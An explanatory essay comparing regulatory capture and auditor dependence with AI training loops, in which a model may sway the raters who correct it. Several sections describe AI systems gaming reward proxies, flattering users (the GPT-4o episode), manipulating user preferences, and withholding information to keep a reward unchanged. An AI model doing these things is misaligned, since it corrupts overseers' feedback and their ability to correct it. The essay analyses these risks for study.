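# Regulatory capture, auditor dependence and AI systems that shape their own feedback

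## The argument from continual correction, and why firms and their overseers bear on it

Regulatory capture is the drift of a public agency toward the interests of the industry it regulates. Auditor dependence is a related problem in accounting. A company pays the auditor who certifies its accounts, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. Economists, lawyers and accountants have studied both problems for decades, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently begun to study a similar one. Developers train AI systems on judgements of the systems' output, and a system rewarded in training for favourable judgements may end up influencing the people or programs that make them.

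Many people who work on AI accept that any score they use in training is an imperfect measure of what they want, but argue that they can keep correcting it. The resemblance to captured regulators and dependent auditors matters here because this argument holds only to the extent that whoever corrects the score is independent of the system being trained.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Hanoi once paid for rat tails because it wanted fewer rats. People cut off the tails, and the rat population grew, according to the AI Safety Book's *How can the use of inaccurate proxies lead AI systems to cause harm?* Tails were a fair sign of dead rats until the city started paying for them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a proxy tends to become unreliable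 once someone optimizes it.

The neutral terms "optimizer" and "corrector" make it easier to compare rat-catchers, companies and computer programs. An optimizer is anything under pressure to score well, such as a profit-seeking firm or an AI system in training. A corrector is the person, body or program whose job is to find and fix the optimizer's errors.

### How training on feedback works

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and developers commonly tune it in a loop. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, picks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. The usual formula gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B)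 − r(A))). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher.

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting version. Raters can judge the updated model's answers, and the cycle repeats.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the variants in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Some developers replace the human rater with another AI model, and others use an automatic checker, such as a test that runs a piece of code. The weakness depends on the rater. An AI judge passes on its blind spots to the model it trains, while a checker that tests only final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. In every variant the model optimizes a proxy, and Wang and colleagues call the difference between an answer's true value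 and its score the "proxy gap".

The gap can open even when training does exactly what its designers set it up to do. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy rewarded surface features of the model's answers, and the experimenters logged a true reward alongside it. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

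### The hopeful argument

Developers need not leave a proxy alone, however. The argument from continual correction runs as follows:

1. Proxies drift away from what people want once a system optimizes them.
2. People notice the drift.
3. They revise the proxy.
4. So the gap between the proxy and what people want stays small.

The argument assumes from the outset that Goodhart's law holds, which makes it more serious than a claim that good measurement is easy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses similar reasoning to justify a policy. The company expects AI to progress through a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases them step by step so that experience with each one can make the next safer. As Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* puts it, the attraction is that researchers who can iterate need not get everything right on the first try.

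Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), proved a version of the argument. In their model, a human cares about several features of the world but can write only some of them into a robot's objective, which serves as a proxy for what the human wants. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best mix is five units of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, a system that fully optimizes the proxy ends with about seven units of each and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14, while the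 total the designer cares about falls from 20 to about 14. The general theorem puts no limit on the loss when a neglected feature can fall far enough.

The outcome changes if the human can return at regular intervals and hand the robot a new proxy. The human names the features that matter most at that moment, the robot improves them for a while, and the human chooses again before the neglected features have fallen too far. Every short stretch yields a gain. This guarantee has conditions, though:

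- The robot must not waste resources. If it might, the human's safest choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.
- The robot must change the world slowly relative to the time between revisions.
- The human must see the state of the world and know which features matter most in it.
- The robot must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy.

The theorem assumes the last condition, and nothing in the proof supplies it.

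Some evidence from actual training fits the hopeful picture. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tracked how well a proxy reward agreed with expert judgement during training. Agreement fell as the model optimized the proxy, but each update to the proxy raised it sharply. With a reward model that gives a single score, agreement dropped again after a few hundred steps, while a proxy trained on full traces held up much better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a technique that starts from a flawed reward function and repairs it.

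Jan Leike leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) uses commercial models as evidence. Anthropic measures misbehaviour with automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke the model under test and another AI model judges the transcript. By that measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, the company's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misconduct. Leike infers that safeguards can develop incrementally along with the models, but grants that people can still read and understand what these models produce, and that many current methods will not work the same way once people cannot.

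Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how society might go wrong by pursuing what it can measure, but in the comments under the essay, Christiano says the median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The premise the argument leaves out

The argument depends on the unstated premise that the optimizer does not affect the corrector's errors. Suppose a rater's judgement of an answer equals the answer's true value plus some error. Revision moves the proxy toward the rater's judgement, so even a perfect revision leaves the error in place. If the error comes from fatigue or carelessness, more raters and more rounds will average much of it away. But if the optimizer affects the error, more rounds give it more opportunities to do so, and the proxy can move closer to the rater's judgement, which developers measure, while moving further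 from the true value, which they care about. Experiments that use expert judgement as their standard, as *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* does, cannot detect this, because they would count a change in the experts' judgement as a change in the true value.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) put the problem in mathematical form. (Leike also made the hopeful case six years later.) They value human feedback as a way to correct a bad reward, but observe that when a system pursues its reward while still learning it, the feedback becomes a target for manipulation. Their running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine who will accept the answer of whichever parent is asked first. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, worth 10 against 1 for medicine. If both parents would give the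 same answer, asking either of them reveals a fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants the most reward asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the learner's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner does not control, which is a stricter property. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded when its own side loses. With or without the swap, its goal is equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins", so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes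 the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The hopeful argument needs feedback that is uninfluenceable, and checking that the average has not moved would not establish that.

The agents in these proofs know how their feedback arises and plan around it, which a language model in ordinary training need not do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) describe another such strategy, in which a robot that expects its designer to rewrite the reward might withhold information to keep the old one. They treat systems this strategic as speculative, but argue that some conflict exists wherever the reward differs from what people value, because the system and the person are then pursuing different things.

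A more ordinary case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI later explained that the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was excessively flattering. Some testers had found it slightly "off", but trials with a small number of users went well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that these results persuaded the company to launch. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. People therefore noticed the drift and revised the proxy, but the check before launch failed because the company gave more weight to the approval of users whom the model had pleased than to the testers' doubts.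 The episode supports the hopeful argument only to the extent that users can be relied on to complain, which they may not do when a fault is harder to see than flattery.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* raises a different difficulty. People can find and fix a fault when they are able to check a transcript, but they have no reliable way to know the right answer when they oversee a system smarter than themselves. This ignorance can arise without any influence on the overseer, and influence can spoil the judgement even of an overseer who is able to see the truth.

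### Why regulators and auditors are the place to look

Regulators and auditors are often experts, with legal powers or access to a company's books, and the firms they judge have a large stake in the verdict. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) summarizes the economist George Stigler's argument that companies have far more reason than citizens to invest in influencing regulators. A change in an environmental rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies, while each failure of regulation harms any one citizen very little. Agencies also recruit from the industries they oversee because they need the expertise, and their staff know that their next job may be a better-paid one in the industry. None of this requires bribery. Regulation and auditing both have a long record of failures, inquiries and reforms, while AI training is too young to have anything comparable.

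The comparison with AI lines up as follows.

| Role | Regulation and auditing | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | The firm | The AI system |
| Corrector | The regulator or auditor | The rater |
| Proxy | Reported profit, or a record of compliance | The reward model's score |
| Whom correction should serve | The public, including investors | Whoever the system should serve |

The reward model fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it both imitates the corrector and produces the score that serves as the proxy. "Capture" also needs a stricter definition than its everyday one, because a firm that changes a regulator's mind with good evidence has not captured the regulator.

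AI involves two loops of this kind, and evidence about firms bears on them differently. For the loop between an AI system and its raters, regulation and auditing offer only an analogy, because a language model pays no fees and has no jobs to offer, so any influence it has on raters must work by other means. The loop between an AI company and its outside evaluators is a direct instance of the older problem. The company has money at stake, and its evaluators may want contracts, access or future employment, as any regulator or auditor might. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) describes several forms that government oversight of AI could take, including compulsory disclosure, registration of models and licences to develop or deploy them. OpenAI reports that it uses external "red teams", outsiders who attack a system to find its faults, and that it works with government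 institutes in the United States and Britain on how to evaluate AI.

The feedback loops overlap at the company, which decides whose ratings to collect and how much they count. When OpenAI weighed its users' approval of GPT-4o against its testers' unease, it was also deciding whether to release its own product.

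## What counts as capturing an overseer

People often call a regulator captured just because one of its decisions benefited an industry. Scholars disagree about how much more is needed, and their definitions range from almost any influence on government to criteria that hardly any case meets.

### Definitions of regulatory capture

In his 2006 review *Regulatory Capture*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. This would include a patients' group persuading a ministry, with evidence, to ban a dangerous drug. In the narrow sense, capture is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. This definition correctly focuses on the relationship between regulators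 and those they regulate, but it doesn't specify which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

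1. An account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Under the last requirement, showing that an industry gained from a rule is not enough to show that the industry was responsible for it. An industry can benefit by coincidence or mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. Carpenter and Moss cite a much-quoted 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter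 shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though many writers have treated it as proof. Carpenter and Moss find proof of industry action elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American airline regulator that probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements.

The public interest is hard to define for a different reason: people disagree about it. Wallach, quoted in Democracy Journal, calls definitions of capture that depend on it "exceptionally demanding" for that reason. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking to the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Investigators could then compare an agency's decisions with something definite, but they would miss cases where an industry had captured the legislature first.

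*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the academic definitions of capture to AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes policy failures in which industry played no role and lobbying that leads to good policy, and it does not mention intent. It covers rules that are too weak as well as Stigler's classic case, in which established firms welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, who named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point, and Wei and colleagues warn against announcing capture while the rules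 are still being debated.

### Corrector capture and its neighbours

Corrector capture is a more general term than regulatory capture, covering raters and auditors as well as public agencies. It is a lasting shift in a corrector's judgements in favour of the optimizer, the firm or AI system being corrected. The optimizer causes this shift by influencing who corrects it, what they know or what they gain. A shift caused by better evidence does not count. A firm might help choose the head of an agency, supply nearly all the data the agency sees, or hire its staff afterwards. The shift is lasting if it carries over to cases the firm has not yet brought.

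This definition keeps Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show a cause but drops intent, because an AI system might change how raters judge without having anything like a purpose. Dropping intent makes capture easier to diagnose, whereas Carpenter and Moss deliberately chose a demanding standard because they think observers diagnose it too often. Without intent, the main protection against careless accusations is the need to show that the optimizer's influence produced the shift.

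Four other things can look like capture from outside.

| | What happens | In regulation | In AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a fixed measure | The optimizer raises its score without improving what the score stands for | A car limits its pollution only during the official test | A model exploits an error in the reward model |
| Deceiving an impartial corrector | The corrector applies sound standards to false facts | A firm submits invented test results | An answer hides a mistake from a rater |
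| Persuading with good evidence | The corrector changes its mind for reasons that would also convince an independent expert | A firm's data show that a limit is needlessly strict | A model shows a doubtful rater a correct proof |
| Honest error | The corrector goes wrong for reasons the optimizer did not cause | An overworked inspector misses a fault | A tired rater picks the worse answer |
| Corrector capture | The optimizer's influence shifts how the corrector judges later cases | Inspectors come to accept a firm's excuses as normal | Raters come to prefer whatever style the model uses |

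Deception is the hardest of these to separate from capture, because both can work through what the corrector knows. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the corrector would do after learning the truth about the case. A deceived corrector would reverse the decision and judge the next case soundly, but a captured one might let the decision stand, or reverse it and make the same mistake next time.

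### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), they turned to software when they realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The official test runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software recognized the test and switched the emission controls fully on, then cut them back in normal driving. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's clues included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen sold about 590,000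 cars with such software in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

The software gamed a fixed measure. It worked without changing anyone's view of what a clean car was, and it would have worked equally well on a fully independent agency that used the same test.

Volkswagen also deceived the regulators. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested the cars itself. For more than 18 months, the Department of Justice reports, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The regulators, still unaware of the truth, kept investigating. The EPA issued its notice of violation on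 September 18, 2015, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that it announced routine screening for defeat devices one week later. Despite years of fraud, the regulators had not changed their standards, and they acted on the facts once they had them.

Europe may be a less clear case. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) looked into alleged maladministration as well as alleged breaches of the law, and noted large discrepancies between laboratory results and emissions on the road. Those discrepancies could have persisted because carmakers influenced officials to keep an unrealistic test, which would be capture, or because officials were only slow to replace it, which would be honest error.

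### When the industry is right

Suppose an agency relaxes a safety limit after the industry shows that the old one prevented no injuries. The industry pushed for the change and profits from it, but this is not capture if the same evidence would have persuaded an agency with no ties to the industry.

Real lobbying is often harder to classify because it can inform and capture at once. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can shift a policymaker's preferences through two kinds of costly action, one of which also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy. The prospect of capturing the policymaker gives the industry a reason to produce more of that information, so making policymakers immune to capture is not always best for the public. A decision shaped by such lobbying may be correct even though the agency has become less reliable. The damage would show later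 if the agency held evidence against the industry to a higher standard than evidence in its favour.

A regulator's sincerity does not settle whether it has been captured either. Borges, in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the firms they supervise and believe that the firms' interests coincide with society's. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the firms had set out to cause it at the public's expense. Under the definition of corrector capture, it counts whenever the belief came from contact with the firms rather than from the merits of their case.

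### Gaming, misleading and changing a rater

A language model can exploit an error in the reward model without changing any rater's opinion, much as the model in *Better Call Reward* exploited a flawed proxy. New ratings from the same people could correct such an error. An answer that hides a mistake does more damage because the false rating becomes part of the training data, but a rater who learned of the mistake would still retract the rating. If the system has changed the raters' standards, new ratings will reflect the changed standards.

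*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate these cases by describing manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training, but it may never act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little data or training to discover how. Finding an incentive is therefore like finding that a firm had a motive, which Carpenter and Moss do not accept as evidence of capture. Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. It matters less for capture, since an inspector who hopes for a job with a company knows where the temptation comes from.

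In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically model people whose standards change. The usual models of training give a person one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues instead use one reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and they let the system's actions change that state of mind as well as the world.

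In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of Bob's scores as Bob gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. With any planning horizon longer than two steps, the best strategy is always to show Bob the conspiracy theories.

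This example is a problem for the argument from continual correction. A developer who worries about the old scores can collect new ones from Bob, but Bob the believer will ask for more of the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call the entrenchment of a person's earlier preferences "reward lock-in" and observe that regular retraining may not undo it.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" counts a system as influencing someone if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition covers causation but doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a propagandist. The paper also notes that attaching a different story to the same numbers can make the influence in its example look desirable. The mathematics can therefore establish influence, but someone still has to judge whether the person received better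 evidence. The paper compares eight possible goals for a system that can change people. Each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

Shortening the planning horizon helps only partly. A system that looks one step ahead has no reason to work on converting Bob, but it may still serve clickbait, which is rewarded at once and loses the user's trust later. Language models trained on raters' comparisons face a similar short-term incentive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that, without special measures, such training may lead a model to win approval by flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Using such a trick to win approval for a single answer is deception or gaming. It becomes capture if raters come to expect the tone, after which further training would reward the model for meeting that expectation.

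### How partial capture affects the remaining error

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why partial capture matters. Let e be the gap between what the proxy rewards and what people want. Each round of optimization adds d to the gap. The corrector then removes a fraction k of whatever error it recognizes, but capture has led it to stop treating a share s of the error as error. The gap in the next round is

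e + d − k(1 − s)e

and it stops changing when the correction equals the growth, at

e = d / (k(1 − s)).

With d = 1 and k = 0.5, an independent corrector (s = 0) holds the error at 2. The steady error rises to 4 at s = 0.5, 10 at s = 0.8 and 20 at s = 0.9, so each equal increase in capture adds more error than the last. At s = 1 there is no steady state, and the error grows by 1 every round.

The corrector's own records would look the same whether it was independent or partly captured. At s = 0.8 the true error settles at 10, but the corrector recognizes only a fifth of it, so it records 2, as an independent corrector would. Working harder would only partly make up for capture. Even if the corrector removed all the error it recognized (k = 1), the true error at s = 0.8 would settle at 5.

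However, a large error does not prove capture. An independent but weak corrector, with s = 0 and k = 0.1, also ends up with an error of 10. An outside measurement would distinguish the two, because it would match the weak corrector's records, which would show the full error, but contradict the captured corrector's.

The model holds s constant, although an optimizer that gains from errors may use those gains to increase its influence. It also assumes that a captured corrector merely overlooks errors, when it might reward them, and that the optimizer adds the same amount of error each round however the corrector responds. The model omits scandals and reforms, which could suddenly lower s.

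## The economic theory of regulatory capture

The small model of partial capture took as given s, the share of error that a corrector overlooks. Economists have tried to explain why an industry can influence its regulator and what a legislature would have to pay to prevent that influence.

### The railroads and their commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate the railroads, after farmers and merchants demanded protection from them. The railroads also supported the bill. The economist John Kay quotes Charles Adams, president of the Union Pacific, who asked a sympathetic congressman for "something having a good sound, but quite harmless". The commission's first chairman was a lawyer who had represented railroads. When the Supreme Court ruled a decade later that a rate-fixing agreement between railroads was illegal, the commission was dismayed.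 Soon afterwards, Congress made it a crime to offer discounts on rates the commission had approved. From then on, in Kay's account, the ICC managed a railroad cartel.

Adams's letter has the same weakness as Olney's, since it shows only what one railroad president hoped for. The ban on discounts is better evidence, because members of a cartel are always tempted to undercut one another and the ban used criminal law to stop them. But small shippers who never received discounts had their own reasons to welcome it.

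In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalized histories like this one into a four-stage life cycle of regulatory agencies. In gestation, reformers campaign for years until a law passes. In youth, the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms outmatch it. By maturity, the reformers have lost interest, and the agency, with few other allies, adapts to the industry. In old age, it mainly protects the existing order until a scandal or crisis starts the cycle again. In Bernstein's pattern, agencies drift toward industry as they age, whereas in Kay's account the railroads got much of what they wanted from the start. Neither explains why the public keeps losing to industries it outnumbers.

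George Stigler came to that problem by studying electricity prices. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation had lowered them for consumers. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they first thought regulators had little power over prices because customers and capital could easily go elsewhere. Stigler gradually gave up this view as evidence accumulated that regulation did have effects, though not the advertised ones.

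### Stigler's argument

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, starts from the state's unique power to compel people lawfully, by taxing them or forbidding them to do business. An industry can use that power to get four things: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or officially fixed prices. Cash is usually the least attractive because new firms enter the industry to share it. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Existing refiners did not have to share the quota with the new refiners that a cash subsidy would have attracted.

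The next premise is that a rule matters far more to a few companies than to any one citizen. Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans comes to about $25 each, which is too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. People also can't vote on oil quotas alone, because they choose a representative every few years and that choice covers hundreds of policies. A small group of refiners can also agree on how to share the cost of lobbying more easily than the public can.

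Politicians need votes and money to stay in office. Stigler imagines a representative who refuses the special requests of ten large industries. All ten will work to elect someone more obliging, while the citizens the refusals protected will barely notice. Stigler concludes that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and designed and run mainly for its benefit. Regulations that clearly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, are exceptions that the same theory should explain.

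In this theory, industries do not get everything they want. An industry cannot keep out rivals if it is too easy to enter, as domestic service is. Politics also changes how firms divide the gains. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption, and the largest received 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler thought it pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads. To get a different commission, people would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads.

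### The evidence from trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. If organized interests set the limits, the limits should be looser where farmers owned many trucks. They should also be looser where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. States with better roads should also allow heavier trucks. All three factors were statistically significant and had effects in the expected direction. The railroads' influence was especially visible in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

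In a second test, Stigler examined why some states licensed barbers, lawyers and other occupations earlier than other states. He expected early licensing where an occupation was large relative to the workforce and concentrated in cities, where its members could organize easily. More than half of the results were not statistically significant, though those that were had the expected sign. When he pooled all the occupations, concentration in cities had a clear effect but size did not. Stigler called the results "not robust", blamed "the crudity of the data", and claimed only "a modicum" of further support from a comparison of licensed with unlicensed occupations.

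The trucking result looks stronger, but it has another possible explanation. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese present this explanation, which they take from Daniel Carpenter. States with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. Similarly, licensing may have come first to cities because more people there were hiring strangers and needed some assurance of quality. A regulator serving the public could have produced either pattern. The rule about railroad stations is harder to explain this way, because passing a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, but this evidence comes from only two states.

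### Peltzman and the limits of a victory

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* mostly describes regulation as an auction with a single winner. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* objects that the theory treats regulators as either subservient to business or unaffected by it. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, expressed the argument mathematically and found that even a winning industry should expect to get less than it wants.

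Peltzman's regulator tries to maximize a political majority

M = n·f − (N − n)·h.

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who benefit from a regulation. Each beneficiary supports the regulator with probability f, and each of the other voters opposes it with probability h. Support rises with the benefit per person, but each extra dollar adds less. Opposition rises faster and faster as the cost per person grows. The regulator therefore increases the transfer only until a small further increase would provoke as much opposition as it gains in support.

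That point comes before the industry's profit reaches its maximum. For example, suppose a monopoly has no production costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is highest, at 2,500, when the price is 50. If the regulator sets the price at 45, the monopoly loses only 25, or 1% of its profit. Consumers gain about 260, a 21% increase in the value they get beyond what they pay. A small price cut from the profit-maximizing level costs the industry almost nothing, so a regulator who needs even a few consumers' votes will make one.

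In the first version of the model, the regulator must treat everyone in a group alike. Without this restriction, the regulator benefits from dividing the groups. Some consumers may get a subsidized price and join the winning side, while some producers pay more than they receive. Peltzman concludes that regulators will not serve a single economic interest exclusively, and reports that Stigler had reached the same conclusion independently.

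Under this theory, partial capture is normal, so a price somewhat below the monopoly level is weak evidence that the regulator is independent. Consumers gain in the example only because their votes matter, and they would lose the lower price if they became inattentive.

### What the agency knows and Congress does not

As Carrigan and Coglianese note, Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who work for them. The economist Jean Tirole provided a way to do so in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986), which models an organization with three levels. A principal at the top wants a job done but cannot observe it closely. An agent at the bottom does the job, and a supervisor between them may learn something useful and may be persuaded to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal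 version 1991). Congress is the principal, an agency is the supervisor, and a regulated monopoly is the agent.

The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress does not. The firm's managers can also reduce costs by working harder, which they dislike. Congress sees the final cost but cannot tell whether a low cost comes from efficient technology or hard work.

As an invented example, suppose the firm makes six units of output, and each unit costs 2 more to make with the inefficient technology. Cutting the cost of a unit by e takes effort that the managers value at e²/2, so each further cut is harder than the last. Congress reimburses production costs and pays a fee for the effort. If it asks an inefficient firm to cut unit costs by 6, the fee must be at least 6²/2 = 18. An efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient and reach the same final cost by cutting only 4, which takes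 effort worth 4²/2 = 8. It keeps the remaining 10 as information rent, the extra gain a firm gets because its overseer does not know its true costs. To stop the pretence, Congress would have to let an efficient firm earn 10 when it reports its technology truthfully.

An agency that finds out which technology the firm has can spare Congress this expense. The model runs in four steps:

1. The firm learns its technology. The agency finds proof of it with some probability and otherwise learns nothing, and the firm knows which.
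2. Congress announces what it will pay the agency for each possible report, and what it will pay the firm.
3. The firm may offer the agency a side payment to hide its proof.
4. The agency reports, the firm produces, and Congress pays them both.

The agency can show its proof or say it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. If the proof shows that the firm is inefficient, the firm has no rent to protect and will offer the agency nothing. If it shows that the firm is efficient, disclosure would eliminate the firm's rent of 10, so the firm will spend up to 10 to keep the agency quiet.

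The agency will not receive the full 10, however. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, and a favour, such as lavish entertainment, is usually worth less to an official than it costs the firm. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ to give the agency something worth 1. (They write λ with a subscript for the firm.) If a fifth of the value disappears on the way, λ is 0.25. Let Φ stand for the firm's rent and R for the reward Congress offers, above the agency's normal pay, for proof that the firm is efficient. The agency reports if

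R ≥ Φ / (1 + λ).

With a rent of 10 and a 20% loss, the reward must be at least 10 / 1.25 = 8. At a reward of 7, the firm could spend 9, the agency would receive 7.2 and hide the proof, and the firm would keep 1. At a reward of 8, the firm would have to spend its entire rent to match the offer, and the model assumes that the agency reports when the two offers are equal. If 60% of a side payment were lost, a reward of 4 would be enough. Rules that make favours harder to deliver therefore reduce the reward needed for an honest report, even when they do not stop all favours.

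### Paying for reports, or leaving less to hide

Congress can pay the reward, but the money comes from taxes, which discourage useful activity. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates that raising a dollar of tax revenue in the United States costs society roughly an extra 30 cents.

The other remedy is to shrink the rent, so that the firm has less to protect. Suppose Congress asks an inefficient firm to cut unit costs by only 4 and pays a fee of 8. An efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient now needs to cut only 2, which takes effort worth 2, so it keeps 6. The reward needed for an honest report falls from 8 to 6 / 1.25 = 4.8. An inefficient firm's production costs 12 more, because six units each cost 2 more, but the fee falls by 10, so the weaker target wastes only 2. Congress uses this target only when the agency has found nothing, because if the agency has proof, Congress can set the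 target that suits the firm.

Laffont and Tirole show that Congress should use both remedies. Even with an incorruptible agency, Congress should weaken the target somewhat to reduce the rent it must leave to an efficient firm when the agency finds nothing. If the firm can influence the agency, the same rent determines the reward Congress must pay the agency for finding proof, so a weaker target saves money in both cases. Suppose the two technologies are equally likely, the agency finds proof three times in four, and each dollar of tax does 30 cents of economic damage. With the other numbers as before, Laffont and Tirole's formulas give a best target of about 5.5 with an incorruptible agency and about 4.4 with one that the firm can influence. Economists call a contract with weaker rewards for cutting costs "low-powered". The extreme case is a cost-plus contract, which reimburses whatever the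 firm spends and gives it no reason to cut costs.

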